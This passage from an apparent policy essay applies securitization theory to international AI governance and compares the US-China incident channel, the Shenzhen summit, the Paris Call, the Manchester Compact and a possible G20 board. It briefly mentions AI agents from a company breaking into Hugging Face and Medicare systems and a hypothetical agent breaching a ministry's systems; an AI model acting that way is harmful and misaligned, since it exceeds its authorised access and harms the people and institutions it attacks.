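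Critics who apply the theory to AI worry first about secrecy. The American executive order of 2 June sets up a classified process for deciding which frontier models it covers, according to Tanner and colleagues. Secrecy has some justification, since explaining publicly what makes a model dangerous could help attackers. But it also prevents outsiders from telling whether officials chose well or whether a company with friends in government got an easier decision.

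Rivalry is another concern, because a government that sees AI as essential to its security will treat a competitor's progress as a threat, and the competitor will probably respond in kind. Similarly, Jinghan Zeng argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that the central government used the language of security to mobilise local officials, companies and the public behind AI, and that tensions with other great powers strengthened the trend. He also thought this approach could damage China's own aims for AI.

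People now cite security to argue for both slowing AI development and speeding it up. Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited the dangers of AI-made biological weapons and loss of control when he argued for slower development and international agreements. The Trump administration cites security as a reason to move faster. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) points out that if national security requires the United States to lead the world in technology, officials can oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous. According to ABC News, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep its lead.

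The difference can be partly explained by the referent object, meaning the thing to be protected. Amodei was talking about the security of humanity, and Trump about the security of the American lead. So a government can call AI a security issue without revealing much about its policy. This is a risk for supporters of international oversight, who may persuade a government that AI is vital to security and then see it build faster and share less.

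Critics also fear that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that people already suffer. When thousands of people signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a pause in AI development, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter ignored existing problems such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. A security council is also poorly suited to discussing job losses or algorithms that wrongly refuse people loans.

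Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI. The headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants remained more worried about the immediate harms throughout. These results are reassuring about public opinion, but they don't show what happens in a small ministry, where the same official may have to choose between a meeting on loss of control and one on workers' rights.

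There is little sign so far that security has displaced other AI issues at the UN. Of the four main themes of the Global Dialogue in July, one was human rights and another was the gap between rich and poor countries. The G7 summit in June, held during the Anthropic shutdown, adopted a declaration on protecting children online.

Others have criticised the theory itself because it describes how people come to accept that something is a threat, but gives little help in deciding whether they are right to. Rita Floyd tried to fix this in *Can securitization theory be used in normative analysis?* (2011) by proposing three conditions for a justified case: there must be an objective threat to something's existence, the thing must be worth protecting, and the response must be appropriate to the threat.

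Under Floyd's conditions, some responses to AI risk are easier to justify than others. An engineered pandemic would clearly be the kind of threat the conditions require, and human lives are worth protecting, but nobody knows how much AI raises the chance of one. A system for reporting incidents would be an appropriate response even if that chance was small, because it imposes little burden and leaves ordinary politics in place. The 18-day ban on foreign users is much harder to justify, especially if other available models could do the same thing, as Anthropic's tests suggested.

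Security institutions can also reduce secrecy, when governments respond to a threat by agreeing to show one another what they have instead of hiding it. States that joined the Chemical Weapons Convention had to declare their stockpiles and let foreign inspectors watch the destruction, which they would hardly have done if chemical weapons had remained a purely national matter.

### Narrower arrangements

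Some people who are alarmed about AI do not want to wait for the UN. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to act immediately. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), he asks governments to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt work on self-improving AI, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Stokel-Walker that countries should handle whatever they can at national level. She thinks the UN should concentrate on cross-border problems, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them.

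Governments have meanwhile turned to smaller or looser agreements.

| Arrangement | Who has joined | What they have promised | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The United States and China | To discuss AI and to have a channel for AI incidents | Nobody |
| Shenzhen summit, November 2026 | The United States and China | To keep humans in control, though the two sides describe this differently | Nobody |
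| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Outside testers in some cases, but no common inspector |
| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November 2026 | Nobody yet | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use | Not yet settled |

The dialogue between the United States and China includes the right countries. After Trump and Xi met in September, the United States announced regular talks on AI and a channel for incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry's systems, Washington could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered an attack. That would directly address the most plausible way a loss of control could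 lead to conflict.

A channel between governments is useful only if one side has accurate information to send and the other will listen. OpenAI took days to link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, and Australia waited months to hear about the break-in at Medicare. Unless the law requires companies to report incidents quickly to their own government, American officials might have nothing to tell Beijing until it had drawn its own conclusions. The other side may also refuse to listen, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

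Such a channel could follow an older model. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters between their warships at sea, and officers from the two navies then met every year to review incidents. They had no outside inspectors, but each side could raise the other's behaviour with people who understood ships. American and Chinese engineers could review AI incidents in the same way, although neither government is publicly known to have promised to report any particular kind of incident.

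The November summit in Shenzhen produced less agreement on AI than the headlines suggested. Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said that the countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

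The missing text matters because "involved" could mean several things. An officer who approves every strike is involved, and so is one who switches on a system in the morning and lets it choose targets all day. Biden and Xi's agreement of November 2024 was narrower, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the White House put it in writing. Later officials can quote that text to the other side, which is much more useful than relying on a colleague's recollection of a conversation.

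The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has more text but fewer powerful signatories. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A company that does not want outsiders to test a model can presumably decide that testing is not appropriate.

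The Call includes the two companies whose models caused the incidents of July 2026, which no treaty between states could have done directly. If OpenAI keeps its promise to share alerts, other companies and governments may hear about the next break-in sooner. Macron's idea of making market entry conditional on accepting the principles would add some pressure, but six countries would have to turn it into law. An earlier Paris Call, on security in cyberspace, also began without the United States in 2018. The United States joined three years later under a different president, so this Call may gain signatories too.

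Britain's plan, the Manchester Compact, is the most ambitious and the least advanced. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed it in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a speech published by his office. Britain will pursue it as chair of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, Russia, India, Brazil and South Africa. Working through the G20 would bring together more of the important governments than the Paris Call has, along with some that speak for poorer regions.

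Agreement on human oversight should be fairly easy. Lepkin endorsed human control for Russia, China's account of the Shenzhen summit uses much the same phrase, and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration on it in September, according to Aguirre. Governments can all accept the principle because it requires nothing specific of them. The compact's provisions on disclosure and independent checks would require more, and the United States is likely to resist them. TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* reports that Kratsios was urging the G20 towards lighter AI regulation in early September.

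The British government has also weakened its negotiating position. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He may want to avoid driving companies away with rules that no other country has. But Britain will then be asking other governments to accept independent checks that its own law does not yet require.

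The G20 takes decisions by consensus and its declarations are not binding, but it has created lasting institutions when its members were frightened enough. Its leaders created the Financial Stability Board at a summit in London in April 2009, during the financial crisis. The board coordinates national financial regulators and has them review one another's work, but it cannot order a country to change its rules. A similar board for AI would not need a treaty or a Security Council vote, but the United States would have to agree to let foreign regulators review the work of its own regulators.
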